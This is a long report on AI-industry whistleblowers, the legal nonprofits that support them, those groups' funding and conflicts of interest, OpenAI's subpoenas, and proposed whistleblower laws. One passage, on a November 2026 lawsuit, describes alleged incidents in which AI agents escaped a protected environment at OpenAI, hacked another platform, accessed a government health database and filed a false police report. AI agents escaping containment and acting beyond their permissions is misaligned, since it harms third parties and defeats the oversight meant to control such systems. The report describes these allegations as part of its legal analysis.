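It is harder to say whether Kim had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation of law, which is required for his main whistleblower claim, under section 1102.5. Kim says he believed xAI's neglect of safety was unlawful. For example, he thought Grok could break weapons laws by giving instructions to users whom xAI had reason to think were violent. xAI might answer that he was warning about what Grok could do in future, not reporting what it had done. His complaints about racial bias may be stronger on this point, because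 they described how the model already behaved.

Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a new model to avoid safety tests required in the European Union, until Musk intervened. That would be a much clearer breach of law, but section 1102.5 covers only federal, state and local rules. SB 53 was not yet in force when Ba fired Kim. Even if it had been, xAI could have argued that Kim, who led research tools, was not responsible for managing catastrophic risk.

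xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the lawsuit. Kim repeated his allegations at a New York City Council hearing on 16 October 2026. A SpaceX government relations manager, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, said there that she did not know about his dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*. Menin's accusation is not evidence of why Ba fired Kim, and a manager who works with governments may well not know about an engineer's dismissal a year earlier.

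Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. Its founder, Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI on safety and heard several of Kim's complaints, so he could be an important witness. xAI's lawyers would probably point out that he and Kim now work together.

### Two disputes over Google's work for Israel

A former Google employee filed a complaint with the SEC in August 2025 and stayed anonymous when the story became public in February 2026. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the internal documents behind the complaint. In July 2024 someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google for help making its Gemini AI identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The person's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company.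 Google's staff made suggestions and ran tests.

Google's published principles at the time ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The company had repeated those principles in federal filings, so the former employee argues that it misled investors. A lawyer might take the same approach in Amira's case.

Google says it gave only standard help-desk advice and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The spending argument is weaker than it sounds because, according to the Post, one Google service lets customers track objects in 1,000 minutes of video for free and charges $0.15 for each further minute. At that price, $200 would cover about 22 more hours of footage, although the customer may have been using a different product.

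The small sum could still help Google with the SEC, because a misleading statement generally has to matter to investors, and one tiny account might not. The complaint also contains no specific evidence that the footage came from Gaza. The SEC declined to comment, and the Post names no lawyer. The former employee may well have one, since anonymous filers need a lawyer to be eligible for an SEC award. But the Post promised anonymity only for its own article, and it does not report whether the SEC knows the person's name.

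In Britain, Foxglove, a nonprofit that takes legal action against technology companies, is supporting a former Google DeepMind engineer in a claim against the company. Michael Newman of the law firm Leigh Day is the engineer's lawyer. Foxglove describes the case in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*.

A Google engineer used internal forums, emails and flyers to object to the company providing cloud computing to Israel's Ministry of Defence. After Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025, the engineer helped organise a petition to restore the ban, which several hundred colleagues signed. Google dismissed the engineer in October 2025, after more flyers and posters. The engineer has brought a claim in the English employment tribunals for unfair dismissal, discrimination because of a belief, and punishment for whistleblowing.

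In the whistleblowing claim, the engineer argues that the disclosures concerned a breach of the legal duty to prevent genocide. Under UK law, the engineer's belief must be reasonable but need not be correct. Google could argue that this duty falls on governments, or that a flyer expressing an opinion does not disclose information. Neither objection applies to the discrimination claim, which depends on how Google treated the engineer's belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. Foxglove's announcement includes no reply from Google, and no result is publicly known.

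### Holly Alpine and Shane Jones at Microsoft

Psst's early case about Microsoft's AI sales to oil companies is the clearest example of one of the five main nonprofits helping an AI insider. According to AIWI, which links to the resulting story in The Atlantic, Psst helped Holly Alpine, a former Microsoft employee. She was concerned about contracts that are legal but meant to increase fossil fuel extraction. In its short entry, AIWI does not give Microsoft's response or report any change to the contracts.

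Shane Jones, another Microsoft employee, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He raised the problem inside the company, then reported it to the FTC and the Senate in 2024. Microsoft kept the product on sale but updated some of its safety features. Jones still works there. The press and people on LinkedIn supported him, but it is not publicly known whether he had a lawyer.

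### Daniel Motaung, a contractor

Daniel Motaung reviewed disturbing Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company working for Meta. Sama dismissed him in 2019 after he tried to organise his colleagues. He described the low pay and psychological harm of the work to TIME in 2022 and sued Sama and Meta in Kenya that May. The Signals Network arranged legal and psychological support for him. Foxglove backed the lawsuit, and Kenyan lawyers represented him in court.

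Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it did not operate in the country. A Kenyan judge rejected that argument in 2023, and an appeal court upheld the decision in September 2024. The rulings let the case continue but did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

Motaung's complaint was about working conditions, not the safety of an AI model. But AI developers also outsource data labeling and model testing, and the rulings may give someone like the contractor in the earlier example a better chance of suing a foreign developer in Kenyan courts.

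### AIWI's collection of 22 cases

AIWI's *Case Studies*, last updated in March 2026, is the most detailed attempt to gather such cases. It describes 22, six with named whistleblowers and 16 based on anonymous sources. AIWI worked with Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that supports whistleblowers. AIWI identified more than 70 cases, then chose those about AI safety or the leading AI companies. It used public documents and asked the whistleblowers to review the drafts, though not all replied. It did not ask the companies to check the facts.

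Kokotajlo and the other Right to Warn signers count as one of the six named cases. The others are Haugen, Jones, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, and Lukasz Krupski of Tesla. Poulson resigned in 2018 over a censored search engine that Google was building for China and later abandoned. Gebru lost her job in 2020 after executives blocked her research on the risks of language models. Her dismissal led to an open letter with 7,000 signatures and an inquiry from Congress.

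Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, which later recalled two million vehicles. He says the company put him under surveillance and punished him. He won two legal cases but received only about £10,000 and remains unemployed.

Three of the six named cases involved legal help, though AIWI thinks this is probably an undercount because people do not always disclose such help. It says it is not publicly known whether Gebru, Jones or Poulson had formal legal support. If one of them did, the share would rise from 50% to 67%.

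AIWI also says that every named case had some effect on the company. However, it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that drew no public scrutiny would be unlikely to appear in the collection. The claim therefore doesn't show how likely speaking out is to work.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* gives the subject, sources and consequences of each of the 16 anonymous cases, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, but names no lawyer or nonprofit that helped in any of them. AIWI counts six cases about OpenAI and five about xAI in its summary, but the entries include seven about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic.

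Some of these insiders took a considerable risk. More than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider that users asked Grok for child sexual abuse material and that Grok sometimes produced it. xAI had made no reports of such material in 2024 to the US clearinghouse that collects them. At Meta, an anonymous employee's disclosure led Reuters to report on an internal policy that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

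Other entries define "AI insider" broadly. The entry on xAI's $200 million Pentagon contract relies on a former Pentagon official and outside analysts. An entry on OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics relies mostly on named leaders of those nonprofits. The only Anthropic entry, about a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI, has six sources, including senior government officials. It doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic sought legal help as a whistleblower, and no such case is publicly known.

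The collection also omits some disclosures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) includes a leak about Project Skippy, in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train Grok. The leak is not among AIWI's 16 anonymous cases. AIWI selected those from 30 it had tracked, so it may have left Skippy out on purpose because the complaint was about privacy.

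### How much of the record belongs to the nonprofits

The table leaves out cases about social media or other products and AIWI's 16 anonymous cases, for which no helper is known. It includes Motaung as an example of a contractor.

| Person | Company | Helper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Lawrence Lessig, pro bono | OpenAI promised not to cancel his equity |
| 13 Right to Warn signers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Lawrence Lessig, pro bono | OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy |
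| Anonymous complainant or complainants | OpenAI | Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto | No public SEC action |
| 12 former employees | OpenAI | Lawrence Lessig | Musk lost the lawsuit |
| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI | Unknown | Lost her job; reason disputed |
| Three researchers | OpenAI | Unknown | Lost their jobs; reason disputed |
| Devin Kim | xAI | Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight | Sued in June 2026; no ruling known |
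| Anonymous former employee | Google | Unknown | No public SEC action |
| Anonymous former engineer | Google DeepMind | Foxglove and Leigh Day | Tribunal claim; no ruling known |
| Holly Alpine | Microsoft | Psst | Published story |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Unknown | Some safety features updated |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Unknown | Lost her job; Google changed its AI ethics work |
| Daniel Motaung | Meta, Sama | The Signals Network, Foxglove and Kenyan lawyers | Kenyan courts allowed the case to continue |

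Nonprofits publicly helped in three of these 13 cases, working with other lawyers in two of them. Private firms or Lessig handled five cases with no known nonprofit involvement, and it is unknown who helped in the other five. Lessig's three cases overlap because Kokotajlo was part of all of them.

Of the five main nonprofits, only Psst and The Signals Network appear in the table. Whistleblower Aid has several clients who worked at Meta, but they are known for a disclosure about virtual reality. No public account of LASST's work appears to name a client.

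The public record probably understates the nonprofits' share of this work. Lawyers have to sign the lawsuits they file, so anyone can see who represents Kim, and private firms bring many of these suits. Nonprofits do a lot of the earlier work, such as advising an engineer not to copy a file or helping one write to a regulator, which may leave no public trace. Kohn's work for the OpenAI whistleblowers became public only because someone in Congress gave the letter to a newspaper.

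Lawyers also generally need a client's permission to reveal whom they represent. All but one of the people The Signals Network supported in 2025 remained anonymous, and some of them could have worked at AI developers. A settlement may require both sides to keep quiet, so even a successful case can remain unknown to the public.

Credit for a case can be hard to assign even when all the names are public. Whistleblower Aid, Mary Inman and Lessig have all represented Haugen, so she could count as the client of a nonprofit, a private firm or a law professor.

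The nonprofits have good reason not to publish more. According to reporting that AIWI cites, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search employees' messages, emails and documents. The tool compared these with news articles to find out who had access to leaked information. If Psst announced that it had recently advised an OpenAI engineer, the company could start looking for that person before any article appeared.

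## Who funds the nonprofits and how independent they are

An AI insider who gets free help from a nonprofit often cannot find out who paid for it. US charities file an annual tax return, Form 990, which shows their income, spending and best-paid staff. They also report large donors to the tax authority, but the law lets most of them leave those names out of the public copy. A donor's name usually becomes public only if the donor or the charity publishes it, or if the donor is a private foundation, which must list its grants in its own return.

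LASST and Psst have the best-known donors of the five groups: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

| | Year | Income | Spending | Publicly named donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Project | 2024 | $4.43 million | $3.46 million | None in its tax filings |
| Whistleblower Aid | 2024 | $1.36 million | $2.14 million | One foundation, for 2020 |
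| The Signals Network | July 2024 to June 2025 | $0.73 million | $0.97 million | None in its tax filings |
| LASST | 2024 | $0.76 million | Not known | Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Psst | Not known | Not known | Not known | Tallinn and Moskovitz |

### The three older groups

Whistleblower Aid, whose legal name is Values United, has the weakest finances of the three. Its income peaked at $3.7 million in 2022 and fell to $1.36 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Values United*, a summary of its tax filings. It spent more than it received in both 2023 and 2024, and at the end of 2024 it owed $517,000 more than it had in assets. A disclosure can take years, so a new client has good reason to ask who would take over their case if the group ran out of money.

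Contributions made up 98% of the group's income in 2024. It earned only $28,000 from its services, so its share of clients' SEC awards cannot have paid for much that year. It also reported transactions with interested parties, a category that includes loans from officers and business with their relatives, but ProPublica does not identify the parties. Some of the group's debt could be money that Tye lent it when he was paying to set it up.

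The filings do not list donors, but Politico reported in October 2021 that a foundation belonging to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar had given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 in 2020. That was about 6% of the group's income that year. Politico also reported that Luminate, another Omidyar organisation, was handling Frances Haugen's press and government relations in Europe.

In *We rely on your donations*, Whistleblower Aid asks people not to donate if they might ever become whistleblowers or need its services. This keeps future clients out of its donor records and avoids any suggestion that a gift buys representation.

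The Government Accountability Project is the largest of the five and had a surplus of almost $1 million in 2024. But ProPublica's *Government Accountability Project Inc* shows that its income from services jumped from $83,000 in 2023 to $1.25 million in 2024. Without that jump, it would have lost about $200,000. The money may have come from legal fees in one or two successful cases, since the group had similar peaks in 2012 and 2016.

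The Signals Network gets 99% of its income from contributions, which fell from $2.2 million in the year to June 2023 to $372,000 the next year, according to ProPublica's *The Signals Network Inc*. Charities often record a multi-year grant in full when the donor promises it, which may explain the difference. By June 2025 the group had $571,000 left, enough for about seven months at its current spending, while requests for its help were growing fast.

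A whistleblower group can name its funders without exposing its clients. WHISPeR, which represents national security whistleblowers, lists Arnold Ventures, Fritt Ord, the Reva & David Logan Foundation and unnamed individual donors as funders in its *Financials*.

Researchers can also search the tax returns of grantmakers. Grantable's *National Whistleblower Center* used this method to trace $1.5 million in grants that a Washington advocacy group received between 2020 and 2024. About 80% of the money came from one funder, the Whistleblower Legal Defense Foundation. A similar search might uncover foundation grants to Whistleblower Aid or The Signals Network, but it would miss direct gifts from individuals.

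### Grants from Tallinn and Moskovitz

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects applications from organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival, recommends grants for a few wealthy donors to pay, and publishes the amounts. Its grantees include LASST, Psst and AIWI.

| | Year | Tallinn | Tallinn, matching pledge | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | 2024 | $278,000 | None | None |
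| LASST | 2025 | $100,000 | $50,000 | None |
| LASST | 2026 | $287,000 | $172,000 | $553,000 |
| Psst | 2026 | $38,000 | $51,000 | $205,000 |
| AIWI | 2025 | $251,000 | None | None |

An organisation receives a matching pledge only if it raises money elsewhere. All these grants are for general support, so neither donor tied them to a particular case.

The 2026 recommendations for LASST total just over $1 million, which is more than its 2024 income. Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and* puts that income at $756,000. If Tallinn's first grant arrived that year, it provided 37% of the income, and the source of most of the rest is unknown. Lucido lists both $0 in spending and a $30,000 salary, so the spending figure must be wrong. LASST ended its first year with $668,000 in assets, so it probably spent at least $88,000.

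Psst's co-founder Rebecca Petras told Jones in 2025 that the group's money came from a private technology foundation and individual donors. Jones does not name the foundation. This gap in Psst's public record matters because the foundation's wealth may come from a technology company, and Psst was set up to expose such companies.

Tallinn's grant to AIWI is listed under AIWI's earlier name, OAISIS, and went through Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the German support group. Tallinn has also funded LASST and Psst, which AIWI recommends in its directory. This connection is relevant because AIWI's profiles are the main public source on the two groups. AIWI also recommends groups with no known link to Tallinn, and nothing suggests that he influenced its choices.

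Tallinn's money also goes to organisations led by the kind of people these legal groups advise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that he give $1.3 million in 2026 to the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo runs, and $135,000 plus a matching pledge to the Center for AI Safety, where Devin Kim is president. Foxglove received a recommendation for $5,000 in 2024. An AI insider who wanted advice from someone with no connection to Tallinn would have fewer choices than it first appears.

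Whitmer has a similar background. Before starting LASST, he spent about a year as general counsel of Effective Ventures Foundation USA, according to Manifund's *Lawyer; Founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*. The charity housed several projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

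### Donors' investments and opinions

Both donors have invested in Anthropic. When the company announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. It is unclear how much either still owns, but even a small early stake could now be very valuable, since Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public.

An Anthropic employee could reasonably worry that LASST would hesitate to harm a company its largest known donors have invested in, and an OpenAI employee might worry that LASST would be too eager to harm Anthropic's competitor. Psst has a similar problem with Meta, which Moskovitz helped found, because it supports Attaullah Baig in his dispute with the company.

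The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chooses grants in a way that partly separates donors from the groups they fund. SFF says that independent assessors recommend the grants and that the panel of assessors changes regularly. The donors' priorities guide the assessors, who may also support other work. This makes it harder for Tallinn to reward LASST for a particular case, though LASST still knows that the money comes from him.

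The best evidence of LASST's independence is that Whitmer is now suing Anthropic to block its development of AI models, a result that could badly hurt the company's shareholders. But the lawsuit is also against four of Anthropic's competitors, so it doesn't show how LASST would treat a whistleblower whose disclosure would damage Anthropic alone.

Lawyers' professional rules offer more direct protection. Each US state has its own rules, most of which follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under Rule 5.4(c), a lawyer may not let someone who pays for a client's representation direct the lawyer's judgement. Rule 1.8(f) also requires the client to consent to the arrangement and the lawyer to keep the client's information confidential. If LASST's defence fund paid Amira's lawyer, LASST could not order the lawyer to reject a settlement or to hand over her evidence.

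These rules do not require a nonprofit to take anyone's case. Donors have most influence before a case is taken, because they decide which groups can afford lawyers and what kinds of problems those lawyers work on. In SFF's 2026 round, Tallinn and Moskovitz both supported PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Their support for LASST helps insiders who fear a catastrophe, but an insider at the same company who wants to report racial bias would need help from a group with a wider remit, such as Psst.

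### When the group wants publicity

Nonprofits with famous clients have much more to tell donors than those whose clients never appear in the news, which helps them raise money. Whistleblower Aid's income rose by 69% in 2022, the year Zatko went public and the year after Haugen did, though it is unclear how much of the rise was due to them.

Some fundraising depends on one person's story. Psst's page on the fundraising site Every.org includes an appeal for "John", who spent more than two years sharing information about American militias with a ProPublica reporter. Psst sought $10,000 to help him move between safe houses and change his identity. The militia story was already public and John needed the money, but appeals like this give anyone looking for the person a little more information.

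The lawyer's duty is to the client, even if the organisation would prefer otherwise. Rule 1.6 generally forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without the client's informed consent. It is broader than attorney-client privilege because it covers everything the lawyer learns in the case, including from other people. Rule 1.8(d) forbids a lawyer to make a deal for book or film rights to the client's story before the representation ends. Lawyers who supervise press officers and fundraisers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that those colleagues also respect confidentiality.

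Suppose Amira's company offers her $300,000 to settle her retaliation claim if she stops talking to the press. A nonprofit might prefer a public trial that exposes the company and sets a precedent. Under Rule 1.2(a), Amira decides whether to settle, and her lawyer must accept the offer if she wants it.

These protections have two weaknesses. A lawyer may sometimes withdraw from a case over a fundamental disagreement with the client, and Amira might struggle to find another lawyer who will work for free. The rules bind lawyers, so they may not cover a support group's press adviser who isn't working for a lawyer. Before sharing a story, a whistleblower should get a written promise that nobody will use it in publicity or fundraising without asking again.

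### The lawsuit against five AI developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI units in San Francisco Superior Court. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists the plaintiffs as the Alliance for Secure AI, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. LASST is not a plaintiff, but Whitmer, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, gives LASST's address and email in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*.

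The plaintiffs allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. They also describe an attempted break-in at the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They argue that the developers know they cannot reliably control their systems.

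California's Unfair Competition Law allows a court to order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. The plaintiffs are asking for such an order, not damages. No ruling in the case is publicly known.

LASST has always combined legal advice with campaigning. Its fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, describes plans for impact litigation, briefs to courts in other people's cases, and requests for government records. But the five defendants in the lawsuit all employ people whom LASST's whistleblower service is meant to help, and the lawsuit could conflict with those people's interests.

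Suppose an Anthropic engineer knows about a similar incident that the company has kept secret, and asks LASST for confidential advice. The plaintiffs would benefit from the engineer's evidence, and Whitmer has a duty to pursue their case vigorously. But the engineer may want to report quietly to the state attorney general and keep their job, and may also own Anthropic shares that would lose value if the plaintiffs won.

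Whitmer could not pass the engineer's information to the plaintiffs without the engineer's consent. Rule 1.7 also restricts lawyers from taking a client when their duties to someone else could seriously limit their work for that client, so he might have to turn the engineer away or get informed written consent from everyone affected. Having another lawyer at LASST take the case would not necessarily solve the problem, because the rules usually treat one lawyer's conflict as shared by the whole office.

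Rule 4.2 creates a less obvious difficulty with current employees. It generally prevents a lawyer from discussing a case with an opponent who has a lawyer, unless that lawyer agrees. When the opponent is a company, the rule also covers some current staff, such as managers who direct its lawyers and employees whose own conduct could make it liable, but not former employees. If the engineer helped cause the incident, Whitmer might not be free to discuss it with them. A lawyer with no part in the lawsuit would not face this restriction.

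LASST could reply that suing AI developers gives its lawyers useful experience, and that it can help insiders find and pay an independent lawyer. The plaintiffs cite news reports, executives' public remarks and a company's share registration in the opening pages of their complaint. Those pages show no sign of confidential information from LASST's clients.

LASST could avoid most of these conflicts by referring employees of the five defendants to outside lawyers, but it is unclear whether it does this routinely. Anyone who works for a defendant should name their employer in their first message, ask whether a lawyer outside the lawsuit can advise them, and share no other details until they have an answer.

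The Government Accountability Project also represents government whistleblowers while suing the government, but its lawsuit over job protections for federal employees would probably help most of its clients. The November lawsuit is harder to reconcile with the interests of AI employees, because it seeks to stop work that pays their salaries.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Campaigning can also give a company a reason to demand a nonprofit's records. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI when it countersued him in April 2025, accusing him of trying to destroy it through press attacks, harassing legal claims and a sham bid for its assets (OpenAI, 2025). The company then subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, looking for evidence that Musk or others were behind them.

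At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas from OpenAI, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) reported that LASST was among them. It is not publicly known exactly what OpenAI asked LASST for, or whether LASST handed anything over.

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin at his home. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, which had supported SB 53 and filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin saying that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

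Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, also received a subpoena at home. He said it effectively demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said Encode's support for Musk and its incomplete disclosure of its funding raised legitimate questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary later said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held shares in competitors worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

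OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode about Musk, because Encode had taken his side in court. Encode says Musk has never funded it, and OpenAI had produced little evidence that he had. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommended grants partly answers O'Leary's broader question. It includes $516,000 from Tallinn for Encode in 2025 and $31,000 for the Midas Project in 2024. Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. This does not show that he directed either group's criticism, and both had campaigned on issues that affected Anthropic too.

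The demand for Calvin's messages about SB 53 is harder to justify, since the bill had no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". In 2026, some nonprofit leaders were still uneasy about the subpoenas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*.

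### What a subpoena could reveal about whistleblowers

In a US federal lawsuit, a lawyer can usually subpoena someone outside the case without asking a judge first. The recipient can object in writing, and the lawyer must then ask a judge to order the documents' release. Encode objected and refused to hand anything over. Calvin told Goldman in October 2025 that OpenAI had not responded. A small nonprofit may therefore be able to resist at little cost, unless the company takes the dispute to a judge.

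A demand like the one Johnston described would be much more dangerous if LASST received it, because a list of the former employees who had contacted its lawyers could expose whistleblowers. Attorney-client privilege should protect what those people said when they asked for legal advice, but it does not always protect their names or the fact that they made contact.

A group that withholds documents as privileged may also have to give the other side a log of them. The log often shows each document's date, author and recipient, which may be enough for a company to identify a source. LASST's lawyers could ask the judge to review the names privately or to let them describe the documents by category.

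Privilege generally does not cover emails between a nonprofit and its donors, or between its press officer and a reporter, though the group may have a different defence for some of these. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights group to reveal its members, because exposure would have discouraged people from joining. Nonprofits have since used similar arguments to protect donors and internal campaign messages, but a judge can reject the argument if the other side has a strong enough need for the information.

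The November lawsuit gives five wealthy companies another chance to look for such records. They can demand documents from the four plaintiffs and could also subpoena LASST about its funding or its contacts with their employees. Judges are usually wary of demands aimed at the other side's lawyers, and LASST would have strong grounds to object to questions about whistleblowers. But the companies could also subpoena a donor or colleague who knows an insider's name, and that person wouldn't have the same protection.

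A group cannot hand over information that it never collected or has already deleted. To protect people it has turned away, Whistleblower Aid therefore deletes their messages. Once a group receives a subpoena, however, it generally has to keep any records the subpoena covers, even those it had planned to delete.

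## Campaigns for stronger AI whistleblower law

OpenAI tried to obtain Encode's messages about SB 53. Encode also wants Congress to protect AI whistleblowers. In 2025, it and 21 other groups, including the Government Accountability Project, The Signals Network and Psst, wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Chuck Grassley's office. Cassidy chairs the committee responsible for the bill.

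The groups wrote that insiders had revealed AI models released without proper safeguards and harm to young people online, and that this conduct was often dangerous but legal. Psst had seen this problem with Holly Alpine, who complained about Microsoft's oil contracts, which were legal. The groups therefore want a law that protects people who report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. AIWI is also asking AI companies to publish their policies for handling employees' concerns.

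### What the federal bill would do

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republican senators and three Democrats. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety, so the engineer in the earlier example would have the same protection as the risk assessor. It sets no minimum size for the company or its models.

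Under the bill, an insider could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The insider would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. They could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act, but not a journalist.

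The wording on failure to respond could cause trouble. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response. This somewhat overstates the burden, because a reasonable belief is enough. But if the assessor discovers a danger in the morning and tells a manager that afternoon, the company could argue that there was no failure to report because it has not yet had time to respond.

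An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The bill offers no whistleblower award, so it would do little to help employees pay for legal advice before a disclosure. But it could help Ben find a lawyer if his company fired him for reporting a specific danger.

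Under the bill, employees would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if it had not reached a final decision within 180 days. Gitau and colleagues give the time limit as six years from the retaliation, or three years from the discovery of the key facts if that is later, but that limit applies only to the lawsuit. The first complaint would follow the procedure in a law protecting airline workers, which sets a 90-day limit for filing. An employee who relied on the longer limit could miss the shorter one and never reach court.

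An advantage of the airline procedure is that the department can order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Gitau and colleagues ask Congress to add such temporary relief, but the bill probably already provides some of it.

### Where the bill stands

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a House version the same day, and it went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Both bills are still pending, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, and neither is known to have passed by early December 2026. Any bills still unfinished when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

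In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment improves on the original bill by adding contractors, but the original already covered them. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another version. It is unclear whether either version includes the amendment.

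A wider AI bill has also included whistleblower protections: a June 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had a section on them. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. It would require the largest developers to publish information about risks and undergo audits. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), does not mention whistleblowers.

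The FRONTIER Act would replace differing state rules with one national standard. If it displaced SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, a California engineer could no longer report violations of those rules, but could still report violations of the new federal rules under section 1102.5. An engineer in a state without such a statute would need Grassley's bill for protection.

### Who supports it and on what terms

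The National Whistleblower Center, a Washington advocacy group, has made passing the bill a central priority. Its board chair is Stephen Kohn, whose law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, filed the SEC complaint about OpenAI's contracts. The firm also campaigns for the bill in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. It could gain clients if the bill passed, but it also has direct experience of the contracts the bill would override.

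In the passages that Grassley's office quoted from the letter to Cassidy, the 22 signers ask for no changes to the bill. Whistleblower Aid, LASST and AIWI did not sign, but this doesn't mean they oppose the bill. AIWI wants Congress to pass it, preferably after strengthening it. Gitau and colleagues, whose analysis AIWI published, also list a December 2025 coalition letter whose signers supported the bill and opposed federal preemption of state law. Those signers would presumably be unhappy with a deal that gave up SB 53 in exchange for new federal protections.

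### The dispute over SB 53

California's law already protects some people who report dangers that aren't illegal, but only if their jobs involve managing the most serious risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The eligibility rule probably excludes most employees of an AI developer, including the engineer in the earlier example.

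Other critics object to how narrowly SB 53 defines the dangers it covers. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill because it has no threshold as high as SB 53's for catastrophic risk. Ganz and Koch (2026) add in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that SB 53 covers only harm that a model causes in certain listed ways. An employee who foresaw a disaster caused in some other way might have no protection, however many people were at risk.

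Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presented it as a way to make AI safer without holding back innovation. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead, and industry groups objected to having different rules in each state. These arguments are about the law as a whole, not about why engineers should have less protection than risk assessors.

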